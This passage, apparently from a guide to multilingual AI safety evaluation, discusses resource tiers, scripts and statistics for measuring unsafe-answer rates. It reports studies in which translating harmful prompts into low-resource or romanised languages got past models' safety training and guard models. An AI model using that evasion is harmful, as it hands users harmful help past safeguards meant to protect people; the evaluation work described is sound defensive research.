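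One ISO code can also cover different varieties on either side of a border, as it does for South African Tsonga and Mozambican Xichangana. Ali and colleagues scored Google's Tsonga translations against human translations in each variety, and the scores were 22.4 for the South African text and 7.1 for the Mozambican one. Some of this gap comes from spelling, such as "sw" in one variety and "sv" in the other, so readers may cope better than the score suggests. Still, a test with a South African translator is weak evidence about the 1.8 million speakers of Xichangana. Naming the variety did not solve the problem, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.5 when told to write Xichangana.

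Creoles, which grow out of contact between languages, can be left out of the frame altogether. Ploeger and colleagues note that some typologists exclude pidgins and creoles because they are hard to place in a family tree. A safety evaluator doesn't need to exclude them and can give them their own stratum. Glottolog already treats pidgins as if they were a family, for convenience.

Listing a creole under its largest parent language has much the same effect as leaving it out. Singlish, an English creole from Singapore with elements of Chinese, Malay and Tamil, would never appear in a test whose "English" prompts are all in standard English. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) had to collect Singlish from online forums and use a toxicity classifier made for it. One model gave toxic replies to 47 percent of unsafe Singlish prompts, and another to 51 percent. The second model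 had no explicit safety training, so Singlish itself may not be the cause.

A creole is also a poor substitute for the languages spoken around it. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), six models refused 40 percent of prompts about political manipulation in English, 32 percent in Nigerian Pidgin and only 12 percent in Yoruba. An evaluator who used Pidgin to represent Nigeria's languages would have missed most of the drop between English and Yoruba.

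Many people mix two languages in one message, but catalogues have no entry for this. Glottolog does list four "mixed languages", but these formed from a mixture and became a community's own language. If the frame ignores mixing, the test will not cover the way many users write. Ten languages make 45 pairs, so listing each combination separately quickly becomes unmanageable. It is simpler to keep one entry per language and write some of its prompts in mixed form. The mixing should be deliberate. In the joint test, English names left in the Farsi prompts mixed the languages by accident, and the annotator could not tell how much this had affected the answers.

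When a language is mainly spoken, the translator has to choose how to write it. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers but no standard spelling. The institutes chose the Hong Kong dialect in traditional characters and said so, so readers know whose Cantonese they tested. A language that nobody writes can't be tested in text. If the model accepts speech, such languages belong in the universe, and the evaluator needs recorded prompts.

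A claim about text does not cover sign languages. If a model accepts video, a single entry for "sign language" would merge more than 200 different languages. Separate entries would be better, but many would be untestable. For example, Glottolog lists a sign language for the Indian village of Dadhkai because deafness is common there, but nobody has published any of the language's vocabulary or grammar.

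### Recording the exclusions

The evaluator should publish the universe, the frame, the rule for what counts as one language, and every exclusion with its reason. When thousands of languages are excluded for the same reason, one line can cover them all if it points to a full list. Glottolog gives each entry a permanent code, which prevents confusion over names. Its classification changes, so the record should also state which version was used.

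Readers of a safety test need to know whether a language was left out for lack of text, translators, a judge or money, because each problem has a different remedy. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) started from an archive in more than 1,000 languages and chose 18, including 16 for which its comparison was "operationally feasible". Readers also need to know about partial gaps. In that study, 219 of the 559 articles had no Basque version, so Basque became an optional part of the panel.

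This example shows part of a record for an invented test of a text chatbot. The universe is all the languages that people in Mozambique write.

| Entry | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | In the frame | Translators and a checked judge available |
| Xichangana | In the frame, separate from Tsonga | South African prompts may not suit Mozambican speakers |
| Xichangana mixed with Portuguese | Tested within Xichangana | Common in messages, but no catalogue entry |
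| Sena | Left out of the frame | Translator found, but nobody to check the judge's labels |
| Mozambican Sign Language | Outside the universe | The chatbot accepts only text |

The last two rows affect the evaluator's claim differently. Leaving out sign language doesn't weaken a claim about text, because the chatbot can't receive sign language. But Sena is part of the universe, so until someone can check the judge's labels for Sena, the evaluator can't say that the chatbot is safe in the languages people write in Mozambique.

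## Grouping languages by how much data exists for them

After choosing a sampling frame, an evaluator can sort its languages into strata. Because safety training rarely covers languages with little text, researchers often sort by *resource tier*, a grade such as high, medium or low for how much text or other data exists in a language. But they assign these grades in different ways. *Latxa* (2024), a paper about a Basque language model, reports that there is no agreed definition of a low-resource language and describes its own five groups as arbitrary.

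### Counting web pages

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web, and AI developers train models on the copies. For each crawl, it publishes the share of pages in each language. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) uses these shares to group languages into tiers, because Common Crawl was the main source of training text for GPT-3. It classes a language as high-resource if it has more than 1 percent of the pages, medium-resource between 0.1 and 1 percent, low-resource between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, and extremely low-resource below that. Deng and colleagues used the same cut-offs for MultiJail but merged the bottom two tiers into one low tier.

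In the table by Lai and colleagues, the share of pages falls steeply from 45.9 percent for English to 6.0 percent for Russian, the next language. Hindi has 602 million speakers but only 0.16 percent of the pages. Swahili has 0.0077 percent, or about one page in 13,000.

Anyone can check a definition like this, and most shares change slowly. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives figures from a January 2025 crawl, in which Arabic had 0.66 percent, almost exactly its share in the older table. But a small change can move a language into a different group. Bengali, at 0.093 percent in the older table, falls just short of medium, and Vietnamese, at 1.03 percent, only just counts as high. Hindi's share rose from 0.16 to 0.20 percent between the two tables, and the same proportional increase would have made Bengali a medium-resource language.

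Researchers who use Common Crawl also choose different cutoffs. *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) has only two tiers and counts Korean as high-resource, although its 0.65 percent share makes it medium-resource for Lai and colleagues. *Latxa* puts English in a group of its own and centres the other groups on Spanish, Danish, Nepali and Somali, each with about a tenth of the share of the language before it. Tenfold steps suit the data better than equal intervals would, since English had about 48,000 times as many pages as Yoruba in January 2025.

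Common Crawl's figures leave out most of the world's languages, because the software that assigns each page one main language can recognise only 160. The figures also don't show which pages a developer discarded, what other text it added, or in which languages it trained the model to refuse.

### Counting datasets and Wikipedia articles

The main alternative comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts 2,485 languages into six classes using two counts. The first is the number of labelled datasets (text to which people have added the answers a program should learn) in two large catalogues. Each dataset counts once, however large it is. The second is the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a measure of ordinary text.

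| Class | Languages | Speakers | Data available | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Virtually none | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some text, almost no labelled data | Fijian, Navajo |
| 2 | 19 | 300 million | A few labelled datasets | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | Plenty of text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Much text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean |
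| 5 | 7 | 2.5 billion | Much of both | English, Spanish |

The classes measure how much data exists for a language, not how many people speak it. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, with 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with 18 million. The two catalogues had 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali, and Wikipedia had 2 million articles in Dutch and 5,500 in Somali.

Safety researchers tend to merge the classes. Yong and colleagues treated classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as medium and classes 4 and 5 as high. These groups resemble the tiers in MultiJail, but they depend partly on labelled datasets, which mattered more for older programs that learned one task at a time than for modern chatbots, which learn a language mostly from ordinary text. The classes also describe the data available in 2020, and a language may have gained much more data since.

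### Where the definitions disagree

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, sorts 18 languages into four tiers by how much training data is available, but gives no numerical cut-offs. Some of the placements seem inconsistent with Common Crawl. Russian is in the second tier, below Spanish, French and German, although it had more pages than any of them in the table by Lai and colleagues. Swahili is in the third tier with Turkish, which had about 110 times as many pages. *MUG-Eval* (2025), a test of how well models write in 30 languages, uses another set of tiers, taken from earlier work by Singh and colleagues.

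| Language | Common Crawl share | Tier by MultiJail's cut-offs | Tier by Joshi class, merged as above | *Minionese* (tier 1 has most data, tier 4 least) | *MUG-Eval* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.67% | Medium | High | 2 | High |
| Hindi | 0.16% | Medium | High | 3 | High |
| Bengali | 0.093% | Low | Medium | Not included | Medium |
| Swahili | 0.0077% | Low | Low | 3 | Low |

All four languages fall into different groups depending on the definition. Hindi is high-resource on some lists, medium on another and in the lower half of the *Minionese* tiers. An evaluator asked to "include two low-resource languages" could count Bengali under one definition but not under another. Two reports of a model's unsafe rate in low-resource languages may therefore cover different languages, even when both researchers have applied their definitions correctly.

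### The same answers in different tiers

The 2023 results of Yong and colleagues show how much the choice of cut-offs matters. They machine-translated their prompts into twelve languages, four from each tier. The table gives the unsafe rate in each language, grouped first by their tiers and then by MultiJail's cut-offs. The averages exclude English.

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers of Yong and colleagues | Italian 0.6, Mandarin 2.7, Arabic 3.7, Hindi 6.5 | Ukrainian 2.3, Hebrew 7.1, Thai 10.4, Bengali 13.3 | Guarani 16.0, Hmong 28.9, Scots Gaelic 43.1, Zulu 53.1 |
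| Average | 3.4% | 8.3% | 35.2% |
| Tiers by Common Crawl share | Italian, Mandarin | Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Thai | Bengali, Guarani, Hmong, Scots Gaelic, Zulu |
| Average | 1.6% | 6.0% | 30.8% |

The average falls in all three tiers, even though only Arabic, Hindi and Bengali have moved and none of GPT-4's answers have changed. Arabic and Hindi had rates above the high-tier average but below the medium-tier average, so moving them from high to medium lowers both averages. Moving Bengali from medium to low lowers the averages of those two tiers for the same reason. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. A developer that changed its tier definition between two reports could show an improvement in every tier without having improved the model.

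The ratio of the low-tier average to the high-tier average also changes, from 10 in the original grouping to 19 in the new one.

Hebrew's place in the new grouping is a guess, because Lai and colleagues don't list its share of the pages. If that share is less than 0.1 percent, the medium average becomes 5.7 percent and the low average changes by four points, to 26.9 percent.

Deng and colleagues piloted MultiJail in 30 languages, ten per tier, with 15 machine-translated prompts. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose from about 11 percent in the high tier to 55 percent in the low tier. The team then kept three languages per tier for the full test but gave no rule for choosing them. In that test, GPT-4's average unsafe rate was 3.60 percent in the high tier, 4.13 percent in the medium tier and 10.16 percent in the low tier. ChatGPT's averages were 4.34, 11.32 and 14.92 percent. Deng and colleagues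 concluded that the unsafe rate is higher for languages with less text.

That conclusion depends partly on which tier Bengali is in. Sorting the nine languages by the merged Joshi classes instead moves Arabic and Korean into the high tier and Bengali into the medium tier, alongside Thai. ChatGPT's averages become 5.8 percent in the high tier, 23.2 percent in the medium tier and 8.3 percent in the low tier. GPT-4's medium and low tiers both average 8.9 percent. Both models are still safest in the languages with the most text, but their averages no longer rise steadily from tier to tier.

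### Success in any language

In the best-known result from Yong and colleagues, translating prompts into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safety training 79 percent of the time. This is an *any-language rate*, which counts a prompt as a success if GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53 percent, in Zulu, and the average of the four was 35 percent.

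An any-language rate can only stay the same or rise when an evaluator adds a language. If the unsafe rates in n languages are p₁ to pₙ, and failures in one language are independent of failures in the others, the any-language rate is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For the four low-resource languages, this gives 84 percent. The measured 79 percent is a little lower because GPT-4 sometimes failed on the same prompts in several languages. Under the same assumption, a model that fails on 8 percent of prompts in every language would have an any-language rate of 28 percent with four languages and 63 percent with twelve, even though it would be no more dangerous in any one of them.

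MultiJail shows the same pattern. GPT-4's unsafe rate averaged 6.0 percent across the nine translated languages, but 27.3 percent of prompts got an unsafe response in at least one of them. For the three low-tier languages alone, that figure was 22.9 percent, so the other six added only about four points.

The any-language rate suits a claim that nobody can get harmful help by changing language, because an attacker who can use translation software needs only one language that works. It is a poor measure of what a Guarani speaker will experience, and it means little unless the evaluator states how many languages it covers. To compare tiers of different sizes, an evaluator with prompt-level labels can calculate the any-language rate for every pair of languages in each tier and compare the tiers' averages.

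More attempts also give a model more chances to fail by luck. Yong et al. and Deng et al. both set the models to choose their most likely words, which removes most of the randomness, so luck probably had little effect on their figures. When a model's answers to the same prompt vary, the evaluator should also send each prompt in English as many times as there are other languages in the comparison.

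### Deflected responses

Low-resource tiers also contain most of the deflected responses. In the 2023 test of GPT-4, deflected responses made up 65.8 percent of the answers in Guarani, almost the same share as in Hmong. The figure was 29.8 percent in Zulu, 11.7 percent in Scots Gaelic and 6 percent or less in every other language.

Leaving out the deflected responses moves Hmong from the third-highest unsafe rate in the low tier to the highest, while Guarani still has the lowest. Of the Hmong answers that were clearly harmful or clearly refusals, 86 percent were harmful, compared with 76 percent in Zulu. The Hmong prompts that GPT-4 understood may have been unusually simple, so this isn't a better estimate of the unsafe rate. But it does suggest that a later model with better Hmong and the same safety training could be much more dangerous.

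Deflected responses can reverse a comparison between tiers. Deng and colleagues tested Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training. Its unsafe rate was 40 percent in the high tier and 29 percent in the low tier, so it looked safer in languages with less data. But 62 percent of its low-tier answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Excluding such answers from both tiers raises the unsafe rate to 44 percent in the high tier and 75 percent in the low tier.

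Researchers also disagree about what counts as a deflected response. When GPT-4 replied that it didn't understand the language, Yong and colleagues counted this as a refusal, reasoning that it protects the user from harm. So some of the refusals in their low tier may reflect poor comprehension. An evaluator can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the shares of harmful answers, refusals and deflected responses in each language, along with the rule for telling them apart.

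### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) on MultiJail's prompts. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total, and collected ten answers to every prompt in all ten languages. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million answers. On a sample of 300, its safe and unsafe labels matched those of two human evaluators 93 and 97 percent of the time.

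English, which has more text than any other language, was the most unsafe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety declines as text becomes scarcer. The 22 were Grok's 16 configurations, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Across all its configurations, Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali, its safest language. The GPT models mostly followed the older pattern of being less safe in languages with less text, and their unsafe rates were often highest in Swahili or Javanese.

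Several of the 22 configurations come from the same model, so they are not 22 independent pieces of evidence. When Zhang and colleagues kept only one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were most unsafe in English, about the same proportion as among all 22.

A model might seem safer in Bengali than in English only because it understands less Bengali. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used a second AI model to look for answers in which Grok had failed to understand the language. It found them in 4 percent of the Javanese answers and 2.2 percent of the Javanese, Swahili and Bengali answers combined. They then recalculated the unsafe rate as

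unsafe answers / (all answers − invalid − blocked − not understood)

where "blocked" means that the company's service returned no answer. No rate rose by as much as one percentage point, and English remained 6 to 10 points less safe than the other three languages. The check covered only Grok, the one family that had shown signs of the problem. It also doesn't show what would happen in Hmong or Guarani, which MultiJail doesn't include.

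Poor translation doesn't explain the result either. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, which other native speakers had translated, and found notable problems in 11 percent. Six were serious mistranslations, including a Bengali prompt in which the word for illegal drugs had become the word for medicine. But translation quality was only weakly related to whether models answered safely. This agrees with an earlier comparison by Deng and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was 11.2 percent with machine translation and 10.2 percent with human translation. Bad translations can greatly distort the results for single prompts, but they probably contribute little to differences between tiers.

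Another possible explanation is that prompts originally written in English work better in English. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely because, if it were the whole explanation, the GPT and Gemini models should also have been most unsafe in English, and none were. The pattern also appeared in XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, though not all the same ones. Eight GPT configurations were new to the group, and eight Grok configurations were no longer in it. So for some models, whether English is the least safe language depends on the prompts and on which other languages are tested.

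Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that helps to explain what a resource tier can and can't capture. It borrows a method from educational testing, in which students differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty. The probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language l is

σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)])

σ converts any number into a probability, and αᵢ sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The ability terms are θⱼ, the model's general safety, and δⱼₗ, the difference between its safety in the language and its general safety. The difficulty terms are βᵢ for the prompt in English, γₗ for the language, and τᵢₗ for any difficulty specific to that prompt in that language.

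A resource tier is the same for every model, so it can serve as a proxy only for γₗ, the part of a language's effect that all models share. It can't capture δⱼₗ, which tended to be negative outside English for GPT and Claude but positive for Grok and DeepSeek. It also can't capture τᵢₗ, because language and type of harm together explained only 8 percent of its variation.

Language alone was a very weak predictor of unsafe answers when Zhang and colleagues tested several predictors on held-out data. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, a predictor using only each language's average rate of unsafe answers identified the unsafe one 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 94 percent for the full predictor. Opposite patterns in different models partly cancel out in these figures, so language may matter a good deal more within a single model. But an evaluator who wants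 one set of strata for many models should not expect resource tier to predict unsafe answers well.

### When tiers make useful strata

Strata improve an estimate when languages in the same group have similar unsafe rates and the groups differ from each other. An evaluator can measure this with

Σ nₜ(mₜ − m)² / Σ (xᵢ − m)²

where xᵢ is the unsafe rate in language i, m is the average over all the languages, and mₜ is the average over the nₜ languages in tier t. The result is the share of the variation between languages that lies between tiers. It would be 1 if every language in a tier had the same rate. Sorting languages into groups at random also gives a result above zero, which averages (k − 1)/(n − 1) for n languages in k groups.

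| Test | Share of variation between tiers | Average for random groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Yong and colleagues, 12 languages | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-4, MultiJail, 9 languages | 75% | 25% |
| ChatGPT, MultiJail, 9 languages | 32% | 25% |

In 2023, data tiers predicted unsafe rates well for GPT-4, but on the same prompts they were hardly better than random groups for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 28.3 percent in Bengali and 7.9 percent in both Swahili and Vietnamese, even though Vietnamese had more than 130 times as many pages in Common Crawl as Swahili.

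Neither way of defining the tiers is clearly better. Swapping the two benchmarks' definitions lowers the share for GPT-4 to at most 62 percent in the test by Yong and colleagues and to 58 percent in MultiJail.

Even when tiers predict a model's unsafe rates on plain requests, they may not do so under deliberate attack. When Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak instruction to every prompt, GPT-4's average unsafe rates were 40 percent in the high tier, 37 percent in the medium and 45 percent in the low. The instruction raised the rate so much in every tier that the amount of text available in a language made little difference. An evaluator testing both plain requests and deliberate attacks may therefore need different strata for each.

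If a developer trains a model in particular languages, the amount of text in a language can also become a poor predictor of how safe the model is in it. SeaLLM-v2, an open model built for Southeast Asian languages, had an unsafe rate of 6 percent in Javanese, compared with 26 percent in Bengali and 30 percent in Swahili, although all three are in MultiJail's low tier. The model was also safer in Javanese than in Arabic or Korean, which have far more text. If a developer publishes the languages it used in safety training, that list will probably make better strata than any count of web pages.

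Without such a list, resource tier is still a sensible default, mainly because it stops an evaluator from testing only languages with plenty of text. English should have its own stratum, since it may be a model's safest language or its most dangerous one. The low tier is usually too broad to treat as one group. Under MultiJail's cut-offs, it runs from Bengali, with 272 million speakers, to languages with no web pages at all. In the four low-tier languages that Yong and colleagues tested, GPT-4's unsafe rate ranged from 16 to 53 percent. The evaluator could divide this tier by how well the model translates harmless sentences from each language, which would separate languages the model understands from those in which it mostly deflects.

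Cut-offs should also be placed where few languages are close to them. Apart from the drop after English, the largest proportional gap in the table by Lai and colleagues is between Bengali, at 0.093 percent, and Tamil, at 0.045 percent. With a cut-off of 0.065 percent, small changes in the data would be less likely to move a language into a different group than with the usual 0.1 percent, which is just above Bengali's share. Whatever the cut-off, the evaluator should publish each language's share and the date of the crawl, so that readers can try other cut-offs and check whether the conclusion still holds.

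## Separating the effect of script from the effect of data

Many languages with little digital text also use a script (a writing system) other than the Latin alphabet. If a model fails more often in one of them, the cause may be the shortage of text, the script or both. Script and amount of text are *confounded* when they vary together in a sample, so that an evaluator can't separate their effects. The evaluator can avoid this only by testing languages that differ in one property but not the other.

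### Why script may matter in itself

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and join the sequences that occur most often in a large body of writing. The usual encoding uses one byte for a plain Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Hebrew letter, and three for a character in Bengali, Thai or Ge'ez, the script of Amharic. The Amharic word for "peace" has three characters and takes up nine bytes, while its Latin spelling, *selam*, takes up five. A tokenizer built from text with very little Ge'ez may cut the word into as many as nine tokens, which could make it harder for the model to process correctly.

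There is little evidence that script has an effect of its own. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* measured how often models acted on harmful requests by calling a tool, and found that this was almost unrelated to bytes per character across seven languages (a correlation of −0.16). Igbo, which uses Latin letters and needs only 1.14 bytes per character, had one of the largest gaps from English. But with only seven languages, a correlation weaker than about 0.75 could plausibly be due to chance, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

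Script may also affect how well the filters around a model work. Developers often add a *guard model*, a separate model that checks prompts for harm. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) notes that guard models are trained mainly on English and a few other languages with plenty of text. Much of that training data must therefore be in Latin script, and a guard model may miss a harmful request in a script that was rare in its training data.

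A model or guard may struggle with text in Latin letters if the language has its own script. Many people type such languages in Latin letters, and the result is called *romanised* text. *Script Gap* (2025), a study of medical triage in Indian languages, reports that 56 percent of messages to one maternal health organisation were romanised. On average, models performed 8.6 percent worse on romanised messages, even though their written reasoning seemed to capture the patient's symptoms.

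### Scripts in the two lists from 2023

The tally of scripts below is new, because neither Yong and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues counted them. It leaves out English and uses each team's own tiers.

| | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, 12 languages | 1 Latin, 3 other | 0 Latin, 4 other | 4 Latin, 0 other |
| MultiJail, 9 languages | 2 Latin, 1 other | 0 Latin, 3 other | 2 Latin, 1 other |
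| Pilot for MultiJail, 30 languages | 7 Latin, 3 other | 2 Latin, 8 other | 2 Latin, 8 other |

Yong and colleagues tested all four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani) in Latin letters. All four medium-resource languages (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew) use other scripts. GPT-4's average unsafe rate was 27 points higher in the low tier than in the medium tier, but moving between these tiers changes the script as well as the amount of text. If having less text adds d points and a non-Latin script adds s points, the comparison shows only that

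d − s = 27

If script has no effect, the shortage of text adds 27 points. The result would be the same if a non-Latin script added 10 points and the shortage added 37, or if a non-Latin script removed 10 points and the shortage added 17. Only the high tier includes both Latin and non-Latin scripts. In that tier, GPT-4's unsafe rate was 0.6 percent in Italian and averaged 4.3 percent in Mandarin, Arabic and Hindi, but one Latin-script language is too few to show an effect of script.

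MultiJail has a similar gap. The languages in its middle tier (Arabic, Korean and Thai) all use non-Latin scripts, so it can't show whether models are more or less safe in medium-resource languages that use Latin script. Indonesian and Swedish would have helped to answer this, but Deng and colleagues included them only in the middle tier of the pilot, not in the full test.

The low tier had the highest unsafe rate in both studies, although its languages all used Latin script in the study by Yong and colleagues and mostly used non-Latin scripts in the MultiJail pilot. Script alone could explain either result, but it could explain both only if it affected GPT-4 and ChatGPT in opposite ways. The shortage of text is therefore the more likely reason the low tiers did worse, but how much of the difference it explains is unknown.

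### One language in another script

A more recent benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, has a cleaner design but the same difficulty. It tests guards for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as sending an email or booking a hotel. Before each call, the guard reads the user's request and the agent's work so far, and decides whether to block the next step. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, took 1,220 of these steps (868 safe and 352 unsafe) from 58 user requests. They translated the requests and left everything else in English, so a changed decision could not come from a change in the agent's action.

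The study used five languages, chosen in advance by their classes in the scheme of Joshi and colleagues, where class 5 has the most data. French, German and Turkish were fixed in a public plan before the study began. Swahili and Amharic were added later, but before any guard had processed the new translations. Because some guards change their verdicts even when the meaning of a request stays the same, the study also included two comparisons: six sets of English rewordings and a placebo that changed only the spaces in the request.

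Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards, though not all of them in every language. The table gives the share of decisions that changed after translation minus the share that changed with the placebo, in percentage points. It covers the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, four of which were built specifically to judge agents.

| Language | Class | Script | All nine small guards | Five general models | Four built for agents |
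|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5 | Latin | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| German | 5 | Latin | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Turkish | 4 | Latin | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Swahili | 2 | Latin | 4.2 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Amharic | 2 | Ge'ez | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

Amharic is the only one of the five languages written in a non-Latin script, so the rise from French to Amharic, which looks like an effect of data, could also be an effect of script. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that separating script from resource level would take more languages than they tested.

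Of the 2.9-point rise from French to Amharic, 2.7 points occur between French and Swahili, which both use Latin letters, so a non-Latin script can't explain most of the rise. Swahili and Amharic are in the same class and differ by only 0.2 points, and the direction of that difference depends on the type of guard.

The kinds of mistakes guards make differ more between the two languages. Nemotron 3.5, a 30-billion-parameter guard, blocked 5.0 percentage points more of the safe steps when the request was in Amharic, but 0.8 points fewer when it was in Swahili. Nine other guards also blocked more safe steps with Amharic requests than with Swahili ones. Nemotron Nano 9B's detection of unsafe steps fell by 7.4 points in Amharic and 3.7 in Swahili. Script might explain these differences, but the Amharic translations may also have been worse. One of the two models that checked the translations accepted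 57 of the 58 Swahili requests but only 51 of the Amharic ones, and nobody on the team could read either language.

Translation hardly changed the decisions of large commercial guards. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same decisions in all five languages, and it made the same decisions in English even without the request. It was judging the agent's actions, so the test does not measure how well it understands Amharic.

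In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested harmful prompts in seven African languages, and Amharic was again the only one in a non-Latin script. Three native speakers labelled five models' answers to 50 prompts in each of six languages. They marked 63.2 percent of the Amharic answers as deflected, compared with 9.6 percent of the Hausa answers. Akinode and colleagues place the two languages at a similar resource level and suggest that script is the main reason for the difference, because tokenizers split Ge'ez much less efficiently than Latin text.

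Other figures from the same benchmark make this explanation less convincing. It includes 100 harmful prompts translated directly from an English benchmark and 343 new ones, first written in English by people in Nigeria and then adapted for each language. Averaged over nine models, the AI judge labelled these shares of answers as deflected:

| | Amharic | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Directly translated prompts | 7% | 9% |
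| New prompts adapted for each language | 37% | 17% |

The Amharic prompts are in Ge'ez script in both sets, but Amharic has more deflections than Hausa in only one of them, so script alone can't explain the difference. Script may matter only for harder prompts, or the adaptation may have worked less well for Ethiopia than for Nigeria, where many people speak Hausa. Languages written in Latin script can also have many deflections. On harmless prompts, eight models deflected an average of 38 percent of the time in Yoruba, which is one such language, and 31 percent in Amharic.

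The AI judge was also least reliable in Amharic, where it agreed with the native speakers on 57 percent of answers, compared with 80 percent in Swahili. But it agreed with them on only 58 percent in Igbo, which uses Latin letters. In both benchmarks, anything unusual about Amharic, including its grammar, its translators or the subjects of its online text, could be mistaken for an effect of script.

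### The same language in two scripts

Comparing two written forms of one language avoids most of this problem. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) did this in 12 South Asian languages, using a program to romanise the prompts. It also included mixed prompts, with lines in both scripts. Averaged over 12 models, the score for giving in to an attack was 0.755 in the native script, 0.416 in romanised text and 0.488 in mixed text. Romanising lowered the score in every language, by 0.23 (Tamil) to 0.43 (Urdu).

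This doesn't mean that models are safer in romanised text, because the score measures compliance with harmless tasks. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri added instructions typical of jailbreaks to these tasks and required models to reply in a fixed format with a decision to comply, refuse or abstain. Complying counted as a failure. A reply that broke the format counted as abstaining, so a model that misunderstood the instructions could get a better score. The effect also varied greatly between models. Romanising lowered the score of Gemma 2 9B by 0.64 but barely changed that of Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages.

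Kabir and colleagues found the opposite effect in Bengali, one of the same languages. They gave six language models the same 2,049 prompts in Bengali script and in romanised form, and asked them to classify each prompt by how harmful it was. The models labelled 47.0 percent of the unsafe prompts as safe in Bengali script and 63.4 percent in romanised form. In *IndicJR*, romanising Bengali lowered the score for giving in from 0.767 to 0.410.

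If models understand romanised Bengali less well, that could explain both results. They may abstain more when asked to complete a task and overlook more harm when asked to classify a prompt. The results for Command A+ in the study by Kabir and colleagues fit this explanation. On prompts that were offensive but didn't ask for harmful help, the model responded appropriately to 71 percent in Bengali script and only 25 percent in romanised form.

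When *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* romanised Hindi and Chinese prompts, four closed-weight models acted on more of the harmful requests, a result that confusion doesn't easily explain. The effect of a script seems to depend on both the model and the task, so evaluators shouldn't assume that it always goes in the same direction.

Guard models show this too. IndicGuard missed 30.3 percent of the unsafe prompts in Bengali script and 62.9 percent in romanised form, while Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on romanised text, missing 51.8 percent compared with 57.3 percent in Bengali script. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on both forms and on text that mixed Bengali with other languages, and it missed less than 1 percent in either script. Its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, which made the task easier,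 but the result suggests that training can remove most of the gap.

Romanising also changes the amount of relevant training data. A model has probably trained on far less Bengali in Latin letters than in Bengali script, and a count of web pages by language doesn't show the difference. A worse result in romanised text may therefore come from a shortage of data. An improvement would be stronger evidence that script matters, because it would have occurred despite less training text. Romanising the Amharic prompts in TukaBench would be a useful test. If models then deflected less, the Ge'ez script would be a likely cause of the original deflections.

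### Crossing tiers with scripts

A *crossed design* includes languages from every combination of two properties. With two tiers and two script groups, there are four combinations, or cells. MultiJail almost has this design if its middle tier is left out. These are ChatGPT's average unsafe rates:

| | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High tier | 5.40% (Italian, Vietnamese) | 2.22% (Chinese) |
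| Low tier | 8.26% (Swahili, Javanese) | 28.25% (Bengali) |

The effect of data is the difference between the tiers, calculated separately for each script group and then averaged:

½ [(8.26 − 5.40) + (28.25 − 2.22)] = 14.4 points

The effect of script is the difference between the script groups, averaged over the tiers:

½ [(2.22 − 5.40) + (28.25 − 8.26)] = 8.4 points

The second average combines two opposite effects. In the high tier, the language in another script was 3 points safer than the two Latin-script languages, but in the low tier it was 20 points less safe. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one property depends on the other. The evaluator should then report the effect of script separately for each tier.

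Both comparisons, however, rest on a single non-Latin language. The 20-point difference may be an effect of non-Latin scripts when data is scarce, or it may be specific to Bengali. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 7.2 points for data and only 1.8 for script. Each cell needs at least two languages, and the non-Latin cells should include two different scripts, so that the result doesn't depend on Ge'ez or Bengali alone.

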